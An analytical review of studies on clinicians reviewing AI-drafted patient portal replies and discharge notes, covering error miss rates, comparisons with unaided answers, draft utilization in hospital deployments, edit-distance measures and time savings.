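The miss rate is enough to judge sign-off as a filter, because the physicians were supposed to remove the errors in the drafts and missed them about two-thirds of the time. Judging whether AI drafts leave patients worse off also requires knowing how often unaided physicians would make the same errors. If 10 of 20 unaided physicians would also have told the family that the child had a stomach bug, the draft would account for only about 5 of the 15 misses. If only one would have, it would account for about 14. Doctors sometimes mistake new diabetes for a virus, so the unaided figure is probably above zero, but a figure near 15 seems unlikely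 for a case with textbook signs.

*Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* reports six omissions in 50 AI-drafted discharge notes. Six physicians had also written notes by hand for the same cases, and 21 of those 36 notes left out the same item as the AI draft. The researchers took this as a sign that the missing items were not very important. Without the handwritten notes, all six omissions would have looked like failures peculiar to the software.

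The MedStar omissions were much more serious, so the same excuse does not apply to them. But the example shows why the two-thirds miss rate cannot be used to estimate the harm that AI drafts add. *Editing with AI* (Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues, 2025) did include a condition in which doctors wrote from scratch, though the doctors were eye surgeons answering questions about cataract surgery.

### Whether real patients would change the result

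The physicians knew that no child was sick. In a clinic, the fear of hurting someone and being sued ought to make a reviewer more careful. A patient's own doctor may also remember something that contradicts the draft, and can check the chart. In a live system, the clinician can also ignore the draft, or can telephone the family, as Emory's policy requires when symptoms need investigation. The MedStar researchers asked the physicians to review and edit every draft, and scored only the text of the reply.

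Other differences would raise the miss rate in practice. People tend to take more care when they know somebody will examine their work, and these physicians were in a study. Outside it, they would review drafts between visits or late in the evening. They would also meet fewer serious errors than 4 in 18, and their trust in the drafts, already high after a single session, might grow after months of use without any visible harm.

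Measuring how often clinicians miss known errors in portal messages in practice would settle the question, but researchers have not done this. The closest evidence comes from clinical notes and is mixed. *For the record*, a review of software that turns spoken consultations into written notes, cites a study in which human review cut clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. That reduction of almost 90% is far better than anything the MedStar physicians achieved. However, speech recognition errors are often easier to see because a misheard word tends to turn a sentence into nonsense, while an error in a fluent reply about stomach viruses does not.

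A recent trial with real patients is more informative because it used a language model and separated the types of error. *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) describes the trial, which randomly assigned 153 children at a pediatric emergency department to have their discharge documents assembled from standard templates or drafted by a language model. The analysis covered 117 cases, 58 with AI drafts. Doctors edited 48 of those drafts before signing. They removed 18 of 22 unsupported statements the model had added, but corrected only 6 of 22 abbreviations it had expanded wrongly.

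The doctors missed 18% of the unsupported additions and 73% of the wrong expansions. Assuming the errors are independent, the 95% intervals are about 7% to 39% and 52% to 87%, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. These doctors, who were caring for real children, did much better than the MedStar physicians at catching unsupported additions but no better at catching wrong expansions.

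The errors that survived seem to have been minor, since raters judged that none of the discrepancies in the final records that physicians use were seriously consequential. This is reassuring, but zero serious errors in 58 AI-assisted records is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%. The drafts also may not have contained any dangerous errors, so the result doesn't show how these doctors would have handled one.

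A likely reason for the contrast is that the doctors had just seen the child. They would notice an invented finding because it contradicted what they remembered, but a wrongly expanded abbreviation reads naturally and is only two or three words long in a document they already believe is right. The earlier study of discharge notes fits this explanation. One AI draft recorded a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied, and five of the six physicians removed them, while the least experienced left them in.

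If this is right, the seriousness of the situation matters less than whether the reviewer has independent knowledge to check the draft against. Portal reviewers often have less of this knowledge than emergency doctors, because they may not have seen the patient for months, or ever. In the ketoacidosis case, though, the warning signs were in the patient's message. Real stakes would help there only to the extent that they made a physician with dozens of other messages waiting reread it before replying.

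## Eye surgeons writing from scratch and editing drafts

In June and July 2025, Sharma and colleagues compared how physicians answered the same messages with and without a draft, which the MedStar study could not do. They studied nine ophthalmologists at two branches of Sankara Eye Hospital, a teaching hospital in India. Each performed at least ten cataract operations a week, replacing the eye's clouded lens with an artificial one.

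The researchers took 144 common questions about the operation from a trial of a patient chatbot at the hospital's Bengaluru branch, which Sachdeva, Ramjee and colleagues described in *Utility of an LLM-powered experts-in-the-loop chatbot* (2025). Three doctors answered each question. One typed an answer into an empty box. Another received a GPT-4o draft and could edit it directly. The third received a draft but could change it only by instructing the model, and the screen then highlighted the model's additions and deletions. Every doctor produced 16 answers in each of the three conditions, and together they produced 432.

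The doctors then rated one another's answers from 1 to 5 for accuracy, completeness and likelihood of harm, without being told how their colleagues had produced them. Each answer had two raters, neither of whom had answered that question.

### Drafted answers against unaided ones

A miss rate such as MedStar's two-thirds doesn't show whether drafts help or hurt patients overall. Suppose a hospital's doctors send 5 harmful answers in every 100 when they start from drafts. The drafts would have halved the number of harmful answers if the same doctors would send 10 in 100 when writing from scratch, but increased it fivefold if they would send only 1.

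In the Indian study, raters scored both kinds of drafted answer significantly higher than the unaided answers for accuracy and completeness, and significantly lower for likelihood of harm.

| | Writing from scratch | Editing the draft | Instructing the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers rated harmful, out of 144 | 14 | 7 | 5 |
| Average length in characters | 90 | 335 | 352 |
| Drafts the doctor changed | no draft | 34 (23.6%) | 51 (35.4%) |
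| Average time per answer | 52 seconds | 28 seconds | 46 seconds |
| Average time when the doctor changed the draft | no draft | 50 seconds | 85 seconds |

The counts of harmful answers, 14 and 7, are too small for a simple comparison to rule out chance, and Sharma and colleagues do not define the rating at which an answer counted as harmful. The average harm ratings are firmer evidence because they use all 432 answers.

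Length probably explains part of the result. Ninety characters is about 15 words, and the drafted answers were almost four times as long. One surgeon said that if a patient asked about swimming after surgery, he would just say no. Such an answer may be correct, but it leaves out things a rater might look for. The paper includes one answer that raters considered inaccurate and harmful, to a patient who asked about complete rest after surgery: "Complete bed rest is not recommended. You can resume your daily activities." If those activities include swimming or working in a dusty field, the patient could get an eye infection. The paper doesn't specify which condition produced this answer, though its length of 75 characters is close to the average for unaided answers.

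Length may also have weakened the blinding. After two sessions of working with GPT-4o's prose, a rater could often have guessed that a polished 60-word paragraph began as an AI draft and a blunt 10-word reply was written from scratch.

The same nine doctors, all from one hospital group, also rated the answers. If they shared an outdated belief, they could miss the error when writing or editing an answer and again when rating it. No outside specialists or patients checked their judgments.

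### Whether the doctors or the model deserve the credit

These ratings do not show that review made the drafts safer. Doctors left 110 of the 144 directly editable drafts unchanged, and 93 of the 144 in the instruction condition, so the raters were mostly grading GPT-4o's own text. To isolate the doctors' contribution, the researchers would have needed a fourth set of answers consisting of the same drafts without review.

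Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 420 papers on people working with generative AI. People with AI did about half a standard deviation better than people alone. But in the experiments that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did about a third of a standard deviation worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. The tasks varied too much for these averages to predict anything about cataract questions, but they show that people can do better with AI than without it and still do worse than the AI alone.

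Few studies of patient messages compare clinicians' unaided replies, unedited AI drafts and clinician-edited drafts. Most of the 23 that Hu and colleagues reviewed rated the model's unedited text or tracked a live deployment, without comparing edited drafts with unaided replies. Tailor, Dalvin and colleagues (2024) compared all three in a 2023 experiment, reported in *A Comparative Study of Responses to Retina Questions*. Thirteen American retina specialists answered 21 common patient questions, one or two each. For each question, the specialist first wrote an answer and then edited GPT-4's answer. Other specialists graded both, along with unedited answers from GPT-4 and four other models, without knowing which was which.

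| | Specialist's own answer | Edited GPT-4 answer | Unedited GPT-4 answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average quality, out of 5 | 3.23 | 3.86 | 3.68 |
| Grades finding nothing missing | 64% | 84% | 90% |
| Grades finding nothing incorrect or inappropriate | 83% | 80% | 90% |
| Grades finding no possible harm | 98% | 86% | 94% |

As in India, the edited drafts scored better than the unaided answers on quality and completeness, but they scored worse on harm. They also scored no better than GPT-4's unedited answers on any of the safety measures.

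The safety figures come from only about 50 grades for each kind of answer, so the gap between 86% and 94% amounts to four grades. The unedited answers were also separate GPT-4 responses to the same questions, not the drafts that the specialists edited. The experiment gives no sign that editing made the drafts safer, but it doesn't establish that editing made them more dangerous. Tailor and colleagues suggest that longer answers have more room for errors and that the specialists may have skimmed them.

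This is a little surprising, because each specialist had just written their own answer to the same question and could check the draft against it. Similar independent knowledge seems to have helped the pediatric emergency doctors remove invented findings from their discharge records.

The two studies may disagree about harm because the doctors' unaided answers were so different. The American specialists wrote 139 words on average and knew that graders would compare their answers with a model's, while the Indian surgeons wrote about 15 words. The studies also used different models (GPT-4 in one, GPT-4o in the other), so length can't be the whole explanation. But a doctor who would otherwise send one curt line has more to gain from a draft than one who would write two careful paragraphs, and a hospital can't tell which its doctors tend to do without reading the replies they already send.

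### Advice that was "not completely wrong"

The Indian surgeons left most drafts alone partly because the drafts were good. One said the AI hadn't made "any blunders." But in group discussions after the task, some also described leaving in advice that differed from their own.

According to one draft, patients could take a "head bath" (wash their hair) a week after surgery. Washing too early can get soap and water into the healing eye. The reviewing surgeon would have said two weeks. He noticed the difference but left the sentence in because it was "not completely wrong," and explained that he edited only where he disagreed strongly.

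His tolerance is defensible here, because hospitals disagree about how long patients should wait. NIOeyes' *Post operative instructions* (2026) say a week, and Aster DM Healthcare's *Health Education Post Surgery (Ophthalmology)* says ten days. Sankara Nethralaya, a different eye hospital from the one in the study, advises three to four weeks in its *General instructions for post operative patients after eye surgery*. Consistency also has some value. Another surgeon pointed out that a hospital would want all its doctors to give the same date for a first follow-up visit, whereas some now say the next day and others the next week.

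Still, patients will reasonably take the reply as the surgeon's own recommendation. A doctor may approve a sentence because it matches the advice they would have given, or only because it isn't bad enough to change. If reviewers approve sentences for the second reason, a department's advice can drift toward what the model tends to recommend, even if no message contains an error. One surgeon worried that the drafts "can manipulate our thinking."

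Sharma and colleagues call this behavior automation bias. It doesn't quite fit the usual definition, since the surgeon had checked the draft against his own judgment and knew they differed. He would have learned nothing new from a warning about AI errors or from highlighting on the words "one week." Making changes easier might have helped more. Several surgeons found direct editing awkward. One said that a new sentence had to match the grammatical standard of the AI's text and that it was hard to see where it should go. When surgeons gave the model instructions instead, it handled both the grammar and the placement.

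The edit counts are consistent with that complaint. On at least 17 of the 144 questions, the doctor who could instruct the model changed the draft while the doctor who could edit directly did not. This may be one reason raters judged the instructed answers less harmful than the directly edited ones, a small but statistically significant difference. But instructing the model also led to errors. When a surgeon asked it to remove the third sentence of an answer, for example, it deleted the second. Highlighting the changes helped doctors notice such mistakes.

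Nobody knows how often doctors let through advice they would not have given. The hair-washing reply would not count as a miss in a test with planted errors, and the hospital's logs would show only an accepted draft. The researchers learned of it because they asked. Doctors don't always let such advice through. In the earlier chatbot trial at the same hospital group, Sachdeva and colleagues found that when doctors corrected facts in medical answers, the changes often reflected personal preference rather than outright inaccuracy. The chatbot asked them each time whether the answer was "accurate and complete," which may have encouraged these corrections.

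### The errors the surgeons corrected

The surgeons did remove some plainly false statements. GPT-4o's draft answer to "Do they put a needle in your eye during cataract surgery?" was no. One surgeon changed this to say that needles are used for some steps. Another, who could only give the model instructions, told it to remove the first sentence, which eliminated the false statement but may have left the patient without a direct answer.

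Another draft told patients to fast for six hours before the operation. A surgeon said this was wrong for cataract surgery, which usually requires only local anesthesia. The surgeon said two hours was enough and a light breakfast was fine.

In both cases the draft contradicted the surgeon's daily routine, so the error was about as easy to catch as a medical error can be. Omissions were harder to catch. When doctors edited directly, they made 39 deletions and 27 substitutions but only 14 additions. One surgeon recalled that when she wrote from scratch she kept asking herself, "Am I forgetting something?", which is the question that leads a reviewer to an omission. With a draft in front of them, doctors focused on scanning the text for things to change. Not asking that question may have done little harm in this study, because the drafts were more complete than what the doctors wrote alone.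 It would do more harm with a message like the one about amlodipine, where the draft leaves out the only thing that matters.

The questions in this study also made review easier than it is in a portal. They were generic and came with no patient record, so the doctors never had to check a medication list or remember a previous visit, and a draft could not confuse one patient's details with another's. Real patients ask about their own cases, and in the chatbot trial, 29% of the chatbot's "I don't know" replies were to questions that required the patient's medical record.

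The researchers planted no errors, so the study has no measure of how often surgeons missed one. The needle and fasting errors are known only because a surgeon caught them. The study also covered only nine surgeons and one operation, so it offers little evidence of how reviewers in other specialties would do.

### Where the time saving came from

The doctors took 52 seconds on average to write an answer from scratch and 28 seconds to edit a draft, including drafts they left unchanged. When they changed a draft, editing took 50 seconds, about as long as writing from scratch. Instructing the model took 85 seconds when they made changes, much longer than writing from scratch.

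Doctors spent about 21 seconds on each draft they left unchanged, a figure that can also be calculated from the averages. The 144 directly editable drafts took an average of 27.9 seconds each, and the 34 that doctors changed took an average of 50.2 seconds. Subtracting the total time for the changed drafts from the total for all 144 leaves the time spent on the 110 unchanged ones. If those questions would otherwise have taken the usual 52 seconds each, the unchanged drafts account for about 98% of all the time saved.

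This calculation may slightly undervalue editing. The drafts that doctors changed may have been answers to harder questions, which would have taken longer than average to answer from scratch. The edited answers were also almost three times as long as the unaided ones, so patients got more text for the same amount of the doctor's time.

Twenty-one seconds is enough to read a 60-word draft once at an ordinary pace, with a few seconds left for the question. A surgeon can spot a false statement about needles in that time, but can't work out what a complete answer would contain and compare the draft with it. The retina specialists, who had longer drafts to check, took 185 seconds to edit an answer and 289 to write one, but they had already thought through each question before they started editing.

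The time saved can shrink when doctors feel obliged to verify everything. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026), three physicians reviewed AI-drafted reports for 24 cases. They changed only about 8% of the content and rated the drafts about as good as their own work, but reported no significant time savings. The researchers attributed this to the physicians still having to check each report in full, however accurate it was.

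## Live deployments: how often clinicians use, edit or discard drafts

In most early deployments in live inboxes, clinicians left at least four out of five AI drafts unused. This would be good for patients if the unused drafts were the bad ones, but it could also be that most staff ignored the tool. In that case, we can't tell from low use how carefully anyone reviewed the drafts that were sent.

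### The pilots of 2023 and early 2024

Stanford's pilot ran from July 10 to August 13, 2023, with 162 clinicians in primary care and in gastroenterology and hepatology. Clinicians' individual utilization rates averaged 20%, counting only replies for which a draft was available.

That average gives a clinician who answered five messages as much weight as one who answered 500. The pooled figure is lower, at about 14%, because clinicians used an average of 8.6 drafts each out of 59.4 available. Workload and exhaustion scores improved among the 73 clinicians who completed surveys before and after, although the time they spent on replies did not change. The improvement is large given how few drafts clinicians used, and the researchers cautioned that novelty and the knowledge of being studied may have contributed.

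Afshar, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt engineering with a large language model to assist providers*, followed 27 physicians at UW Health in Wisconsin from April 30 to December 12, 2023. GPT-4 produced 7,605 drafts, and the physicians edited and sent 1,327 (17.5%). This is a percentage of all drafts generated, whether or not anyone replied to the message.

At the end of August, the Wisconsin team replaced its original prompt. They had ChatGPT paraphrase it 20 times, kept the five versions with the most predictable wording, added sample replies, and chose the version whose output came closest to answers written by experts. The physicians seemed to like the new drafts better, giving a thumbs-down to 8.2% of them, down from 12.0%. But they used a smaller share, 549 of 3,723 (15%) compared with 778 of 3,882 (20%) before. Afshar and colleagues suggested that the physicians had already made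 up their minds about the tool and did not change their habits when it improved.

In December the hospital added 17 nurses and gave users more training. Over the next two months, the enlarged group used 920 of 2,573 drafts, or 35.8%. Because the hospital made both changes at the same time, the increase could be due to the added nurses, the training or both.

*Utility of Artificial Intelligence–Generative Draft Replies to Patient Messages* (English, Laughlin and colleagues, 2024) covers nine clinics at UCHealth in Colorado from September 2023 to March 2024. The 166 users, who included nurses, medical assistants, physicians and advanced practice providers, used 2,596 of 21,323 drafts (12%). The researchers did not specify what counted as use.

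### Larger samples and closer measurements

Mandal and colleagues (2025), in *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication*, analyzed audit logs, the record system's automatic list of what each user does and when. They covered 75 staff at a large health system in New York City from October 2023 to August 2024. NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings* puts the total at more than 55,000 patient messages. Staff chose "start with draft" in 19.4% of the cases where the system showed them one. The rate rose from 12% to 20% as the health system refined its prompts, with the clearest gains among physicians. (TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* describes the 12% and 20% as shares of providers, but they are shares of drafts or replies.)

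The New York system drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that staff never answered in writing. Many messages need no written answer, for example because the patient is only saying thank you or a nurse phones instead. If the 19.4% is a share of written replies, as the "start with draft" button suggests, staff used about 4% of all drafts. That would be far lower than Wisconsin's 17.5%, which is also a share of all drafts.

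The median response took 331 seconds when staff started from a draft and 355 seconds when they wrote from scratch, a difference of 24 seconds, or about 7%. Staff would use about four drafts per 100 messages, so even if drafts caused the whole difference, they would save only 96 seconds in total. Spending one second on each of the other 96 drafts would cancel that saving, and reading a draft would take much longer. The researchers, quoted by TechTarget, estimated that reading a draft adds 135% to the time needed to read the patient's message alone. They could not tell whether staff had read the drafts they left unused.

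*AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues, 2025) examined 919 replies by 100 clinicians in 14 specialties at the university hospital in Groningen, the Netherlands, from March 1 to June 19, 2024. Clinicians started from the draft in 529 replies (58%), about three times Stanford's rate. But in 302 of the 529, a word-matching score showed less than 10% overlap between the draft and the sent reply. The researchers suspected that some clinicians had clicked on the draft by accident and then deleted it. Excluding those 302 replies, clinicians used the draft in 227 (25% of all replies).

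The true share is probably between 25% and 58%. On a second word-matching score, the 302 supposedly rewritten replies had a median overlap of 58% with their drafts, compared with 16% for replies started from a blank page, so many of the 302 seem to have kept much of the draft's wording.

The Groningen hospital also instructed the model not to give medical advice, an unusual restriction meant to comply with European rules on medical devices. This must have made many drafts less useful to doctors answering medical questions.

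| Deployment | Dates | Staff | Denominator | What counted as use | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford | July–Aug. 2023 | 162 | 9,621 replies with a draft available | Clicking "start with draft" | 20% (average of individual rates) |
| Wisconsin | April–Dec. 2023 | 27 | 7,605 drafts | Sending the draft after editing | 17.5% |
| Wisconsin, with nurses | Dec. 2023–Feb. 2024 | 44 | 2,573 drafts | Sending the draft after editing | 35.8% |
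| Colorado | Sept. 2023–March 2024 | 166 | 21,323 drafts | Not specified | 12% |
| New York | Oct. 2023–Aug. 2024 | 75 | Cases where a draft was shown | Clicking "start with draft" | 19.4% |
| Groningen | March–June 2024 | 100 | 919 replies | Starting from the draft | 58% |

Another American pilot had a higher rate of use than most of these. In *An AI-Powered Strategy for Managing Patient Messaging Load and Reducing Burnout* (2025), 323 clinicians and support staff in 13 specialties used an average of 38% of drafts between August 2023 and July 2024.

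All of these rates describe drafts from 2023 and 2024, so they are a poor guide to how often clinicians use drafts from current models. A newer study, covered in November 2026, looked at reply speed. Overton (2026) reports in *AI-drafted responses to patient messages linked to faster reply times* that replies took longer to go out after clinicians adopted a drafting tool, but went out faster when clinicians used the drafts, and that after-hours work did not fall. Yesil (2026) similarly warns in *AI Portal Replies Do Not Always Save Time* that drafts can slow communication across a hospital network unless clinicians engage with them.

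These two results are compatible. Unused drafts may take time to read, as the New York researchers feared. Clinicians may also use drafts mainly for easy messages, which they would have answered quickly anyway. The same selection may have affected New York's 24-second result, since staff there chose which drafts to use.

### Physicians, nurses and support staff

Use of drafts varied widely between professions, and the pattern differed from place to place. At Stanford, the average rate of use was 44% for primary care pharmacists, 29% for gastroenterology nurses, 15% for primary care physicians and advanced practice providers, and 11% for primary care nurses. The pharmacists answered few messages, so they used only about 40 drafts. The ten gastroenterology nurses used about 450, nearly a third of all the drafts used in the pilot.

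Nurses in Colorado also liked the drafts much more than their colleagues did:

| Statement about the drafting tool | Nurses who agreed (of 12) | Medical assistants (of 14) | Physicians and advanced practice providers (of 43) |
|---|---|---|---|
| I can reply more quickly | 92% | 50% | 46% |
| Minimal risk of giving incorrect information | 67% | 14% | 28% |
| I can address more messages without forwarding | 75% | 21% | not reported |

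English and colleagues suggest that the groups receive different messages. Physicians may get the complicated ones, which are harder for the model, while medical assistants may consider any draft with clinical content outside their role. One draft, for example, raised the possibility that a patient's runny nose was a spinal fluid leak. The researchers thought this might have suited a neurosurgery clinic but was not relevant in the clinic that received it. The model had no information about the type of clinic.

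In the 13-specialty pilot, clinicians used 43% of drafts and scheduling staff used 33%. Support staff saved 23 seconds per message with a draft, but clinicians saved only three, so clinicians must have had other reasons for using the drafts. Perhaps editing felt easier than composing. In New York, physicians preferred short, neutral drafts and support staff preferred warmer ones, so a single prompt for everyone will probably suit one group better than the other.

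These differences matter for safety because drafts can change who does the reviewing. Nine of the 12 Colorado nurses said the tool let them handle more messages without forwarding them. TechTarget reports that drafts in New York allowed support staff to handle more messages. When a nurse answers a message alone, a physician saves time but no second person reads the message. An experienced triage nurse may be better than a hurried physician at recognizing that a sore calf and breathlessness need same-day attention. A scheduler who gets the same message with a friendly draft about ankle swelling is less likely to notice. A clinic-wide utilization rate doesn't show whether a nurse or a scheduler reviewed the draft.

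### What the logs can and cannot show

An audit log records when a clinician opened a message, whether she clicked "start with draft" and when she sent the reply. Researchers can also compare the draft with the final text to calculate the edit distance and the change in length. Guo and colleagues found that studies of AI-drafted replies commonly measured length and edit distance.

A log can't show whether the clinician checked the draft against the patient's record. It might show that she opened the medication list, but she could have done so to renew a prescription. If she sent the draft unchanged, the log looks the same whether she checked every fact or read only the first line.

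Edit distance seems more informative because it measures how much the clinician changed the text. The Wisconsin team used a version that also counts swapping two neighboring characters as one edit, and converted it to a similarity score from 0 to 1. They classed scores of at least 0.975 as identical or nearly identical, scores from about 0.67 up to 0.975 as similar, and lower scores as different.

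A similarity score based on edit distance can make the least important edit look like the most thorough review. One such score is 1 minus the edit distance divided by the length of the longer text. If a clinician corrects a dose in a 400-character draft from 50 mg to 25 mg, she changes two characters and the score is 0.995. The reply counts as nearly identical to the draft, though she may have prevented an overdose. If she instead adds "Please go to the emergency room today," the score is about 0.91, but rewriting the greeting and closing line could produce the same score. If she only deletes 200 characters of harmless pleasantries, the score falls to 0.5 and the reply counts as different.

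The denominator causes trouble here too. Hu and colleagues summarize the Wisconsin result by saying that physicians used only 2.6% of drafts with little or no editing. This figure, 202 drafts, is a share of all 7,605, most of which nobody used. Among the 1,327 drafts that physicians did use, the results were:

| Final reply compared with the draft | Used drafts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Identical or nearly identical | 202 | 15% |
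| Similar | 502 | 38% |
| Different | 623 | 47% |

The last row was calculated by subtraction because Afshar and colleagues combined heavily edited drafts with unused ones. On that basis, physicians sent about one in seven of the drafts they used almost unchanged, a much higher share than 2.6%. These figures don't show whether those 202 drafts were correct.

The Groningen study doesn't show that clinicians used the drafts safely, although the researchers concluded that the clinicians' use and adjustment of them "implicates safe use." Nobody checked the sent replies for errors, and word-matching scores can't distinguish a correction from a change of style. The MedStar physicians often edited a faulty draft but left the error in.

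Some edits clearly change the medical content. In one Groningen exchange, the draft reply to a patient who had had norovirus recommended waiting three weeks after the symptoms before sending a stool sample. The clinician recommended four weeks for the planned test and added that a high result might call for further cultures. But someone has to read both texts to find such changes, and deciding whether three weeks was an error requires a medical opinion.

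Many other edits concern logistics. *Physician edits to artificial intelligence (AI)-generated messages to patients* (Xi, 2026) reports that messages about clinical interpretation took the most time each, but scheduling edits took more time in total because they were so frequent.

Researchers are developing measures that focus more on content. *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (2026) separately estimates how much a clinician would have to add to a draft and how much they would have to delete. This is useful because errors of omission require additions. But the estimates still measure the amount of editing, and a missing short warning can matter more than three missing paragraphs of explanation.

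### Two explanations for low use

One explanation for low use is that clinicians read each draft, discard those that are wrong or unhelpful, and edit the rest. If so, the choice between "start with draft" and "start blank reply" is itself a safety check, made before any editing.

The other explanation is that most clinicians have stopped looking at the drafts, or never started, and a minority use them routinely. In that case, the drafts that are sent would contain about as many errors as the ones that aren't, and their safety would depend entirely on a few clinicians who may be unusually careful or unusually trusting.

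Suppose two clinics each receive 1,000 drafts, of which 100 contain a serious error, and each uses 200. Perhaps 5 of the 200 contain a serious error at the first clinic, where clinicians screen drafts well, compared with about 20 at the second, where they ignore most drafts regardless of quality. Both clinics report a utilization rate of 20%, but reviewers at the second have four times as many serious errors to catch.

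The deployments provide some support for each explanation. One Stanford clinician's complaint fits screening, because it was about having to "read the actual draft before starting to work on the actual request" in case the draft was not appropriate. In *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication*, physicians spent longer reading once drafts appeared, which suggests that at least some of them read the drafts. In New York, use of drafts rose from 12% to 20% after changes to the prompt. This also fits screening, since people who read drafts should use more of them when they get better.

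Wisconsin's physicians used fewer drafts after an apparent improvement, as if they had stopped paying attention. They also gave a thumbs-down to at most 775 of the 6,278 drafts they did not use, or 12%. Doing so was optional, so this doesn't prove that they were content with the rest, but 12% is low if they were rejecting drafts on their merits.

The Groningen timings also suggest that clinicians left some drafts unread. Clinicians who began with a blank reply did so a median of 34 seconds after last opening the message, compared with 53 or 54 seconds for those who began with the draft. The typical draft was about 50 words long, which takes around 15 seconds to read, so the difference is roughly what one would expect if many of the clinicians who started blank had not read the draft. This evidence is far from conclusive, because the times varied greatly and some clinicians may have needed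 only a glance to see that a draft was useless. Messages that prompted a blank reply may also have been shorter.

Use also depended heavily on the department. In Groningen, orthopedic clinicians started from the draft in all 27 of their replies and neurologists in 95% of theirs, while gastroenterologists did so in 30% and oncologists in 21%. Every specialty had the same prompts, though draft quality could still have varied with the kind of question. Orthopedic clinicians rejected no drafts at the outset, so any screening had to happen during editing. By the stricter measure, they kept a meaningful part of the draft only 41% of the time.

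Physicians seem willing to use more drafts when they have to evaluate each one. The two Ohio State physicians were willing to use roughly half of the drafts they reviewed, even though those came from an older model than the GPT-4 used at Stanford and in Wisconsin and Colorado. Poor quality alone can't easily explain the much lower rates in live inboxes. Part of the gap may come from clinicians who prefer to telephone, or who can type "Yes, I'll send it" faster than they can read a paragraph. Skipping drafts for these reasons is sensible, but it doesn't screen out dangerous ones.

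The most plausible explanation is that some clinicians screen drafts and many others ignore them. The proportions probably differ between clinics and can't be determined from a utilization rate.

### Evidence that would separate screening from neglect

Hospitals could learn more by having independent experts grade both the drafts clinicians use and those they discard. An audit by Chen and colleagues at Stanford found 0.27 errors per used draft and 0.69 per discarded draft. This is consistent with clinicians screening out flawed drafts, but the same pattern could appear if the model makes fewer errors on simple messages and clinicians also prefer to use drafts for those messages. A stronger test would compare drafts that the same clinician used and discarded for messages of similar difficulty.

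Better still, a hospital could run an experiment, randomly assigning each clinician drafts from two models without revealing which model wrote them. Clinicians who screen drafts would use more from the better model, while clinicians who ignore the tool would use few from either. This would avoid a weakness of the Wisconsin and New York comparisons, in which staff gained experience with the tool as the prompts changed.

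It would also help to know who reads the drafts. The software could hide each draft until the clinician asks for it, and log the request. A clinician who never opens drafts can't be screening them, though opening one doesn't prove that the clinician read it carefully. The extra click would discourage use, so this measurement would work best in a short trial.

None of these tests would show how well regular users correct the drafts they choose. To measure that, researchers would have to give heavy and light users drafts with planted errors and compare their miss rates. If heavy users catch more errors, perhaps because they have learned the model's typical mistakes, it would be fairly harmless for other clinicians to ignore the drafts. If heavy users catch fewer, the least careful reviewers are handling most of the drafts that get used.

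### What happens when drafts improve and use rises

The low rates of draft use in 2023 and 2024 may not last. Replacing Epic's drafts with ones from the higher-rated models in *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* could lead clinicians to use more of them, though Wisconsin's experience suggests that habits may change slowly.

Better drafts contain fewer errors, but higher use exposes more patients to the errors that remain. Suppose a clinic sends 1,000 replies, each with a draft available. At first, 10% of the drafts contain a serious error, and clinicians choose 20% to use without first screening them for errors. Later, only 4% contain a serious error, but clinicians use 80%. In both periods, reviewers miss 60% of the errors in the drafts they use.

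| In 1,000 replies | Weaker drafts, 20% used | Better drafts, 80% used |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty drafts used | 20 | 32 |
| Errors sent from drafts | 12 | 19 |
| Errors in handwritten replies, if 5% contain one | 40 | 10 |
| Total errors sent | 52 | 29 |

Although the drafts became much safer, errors that reached patients from drafts rose from 12 to 19. Total errors still fell because the drafts replaced handwritten replies that contained even more errors. If only 1% of handwritten replies contained a serious error, the total would rise slightly, from 20 to 21.

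Higher use compares less favorably if clinicians had been screening out faulty drafts. If they had originally discarded most of the faulty ones, so that only 5 of the 200 drafts they used were faulty, they would have sent 3 errors from drafts. With a 1% error rate in handwritten replies, total errors would then rise from 11 to 21 as clinicians moved from choosing drafts selectively to using most of them. The clinic's utilization rate would not show that this screening had been lost.

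The calculation also assumes that clinicians review just as carefully after months of using better drafts. *Trusted but Not Fully Verified* gives reason to doubt this. It surveyed healthcare professionals who used generative AI for clinical documents such as discharge summaries. Respondents said they checked an average of 70% of the AI's outputs line by line, and those who trusted the AI more checked less completely. The survey found only a correlation and did not cover portal messages. But if growing trust raised the miss rate in the invented clinic from 60% to 80%, the errors sent from the better drafts would increase from 19 to 26.

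## Reading and editing time in San Diego and later studies

Hospitals brought in drafting tools largely to relieve overloaded inboxes. Olsen, citing a study in *JAMA*, reported a 153% rise in patient-written messages, or about 20% a year. At that rate, a clinic that received 40 such messages a day in 2020 would have received about 100 a day in 2025. Office visits also rose, so the messages seem to have added to appointments rather than replaced them.

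Researchers have therefore often asked whether drafts save time. Their answers also offer indirect evidence about review, because checking a draft properly takes time.

### A randomized trial with a waiting list

In the summer of 2023, researchers at UC San Diego Health ran what was apparently the first randomized evaluation of AI drafts in a live inbox, published as *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication*. Fifty-two primary care physicians volunteered. The researchers randomly chose 25 to get drafts immediately and used the other 27, who waited three weeks, as a comparison group. They also tracked 70 physicians in the same departments who had not volunteered and never got drafts. This group helped show whether the waiting physicians changed their habits simply because they expected the tool.

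The times came from the record system's log. Reading time ran from when the physician most recently selected the message to when they clicked to begin a reply. Reply time ran from that click until they sent the message.

| Median seconds per message | Three weeks before | Weeks 1–3 | Weeks 4–6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, drafts from week 1 | 26 | 31 | 31 |
| Reading, drafts from week 4 | 25 | 29 | 32 |
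| Reading, no drafts | 21 | 22 | 23 |
| Replying, drafts from week 1 | 70 | 60 | 65 |
| Replying, drafts from week 4 | 71 | 64 | 71 |
| Replying, no drafts | 58 | 56 | 60 |

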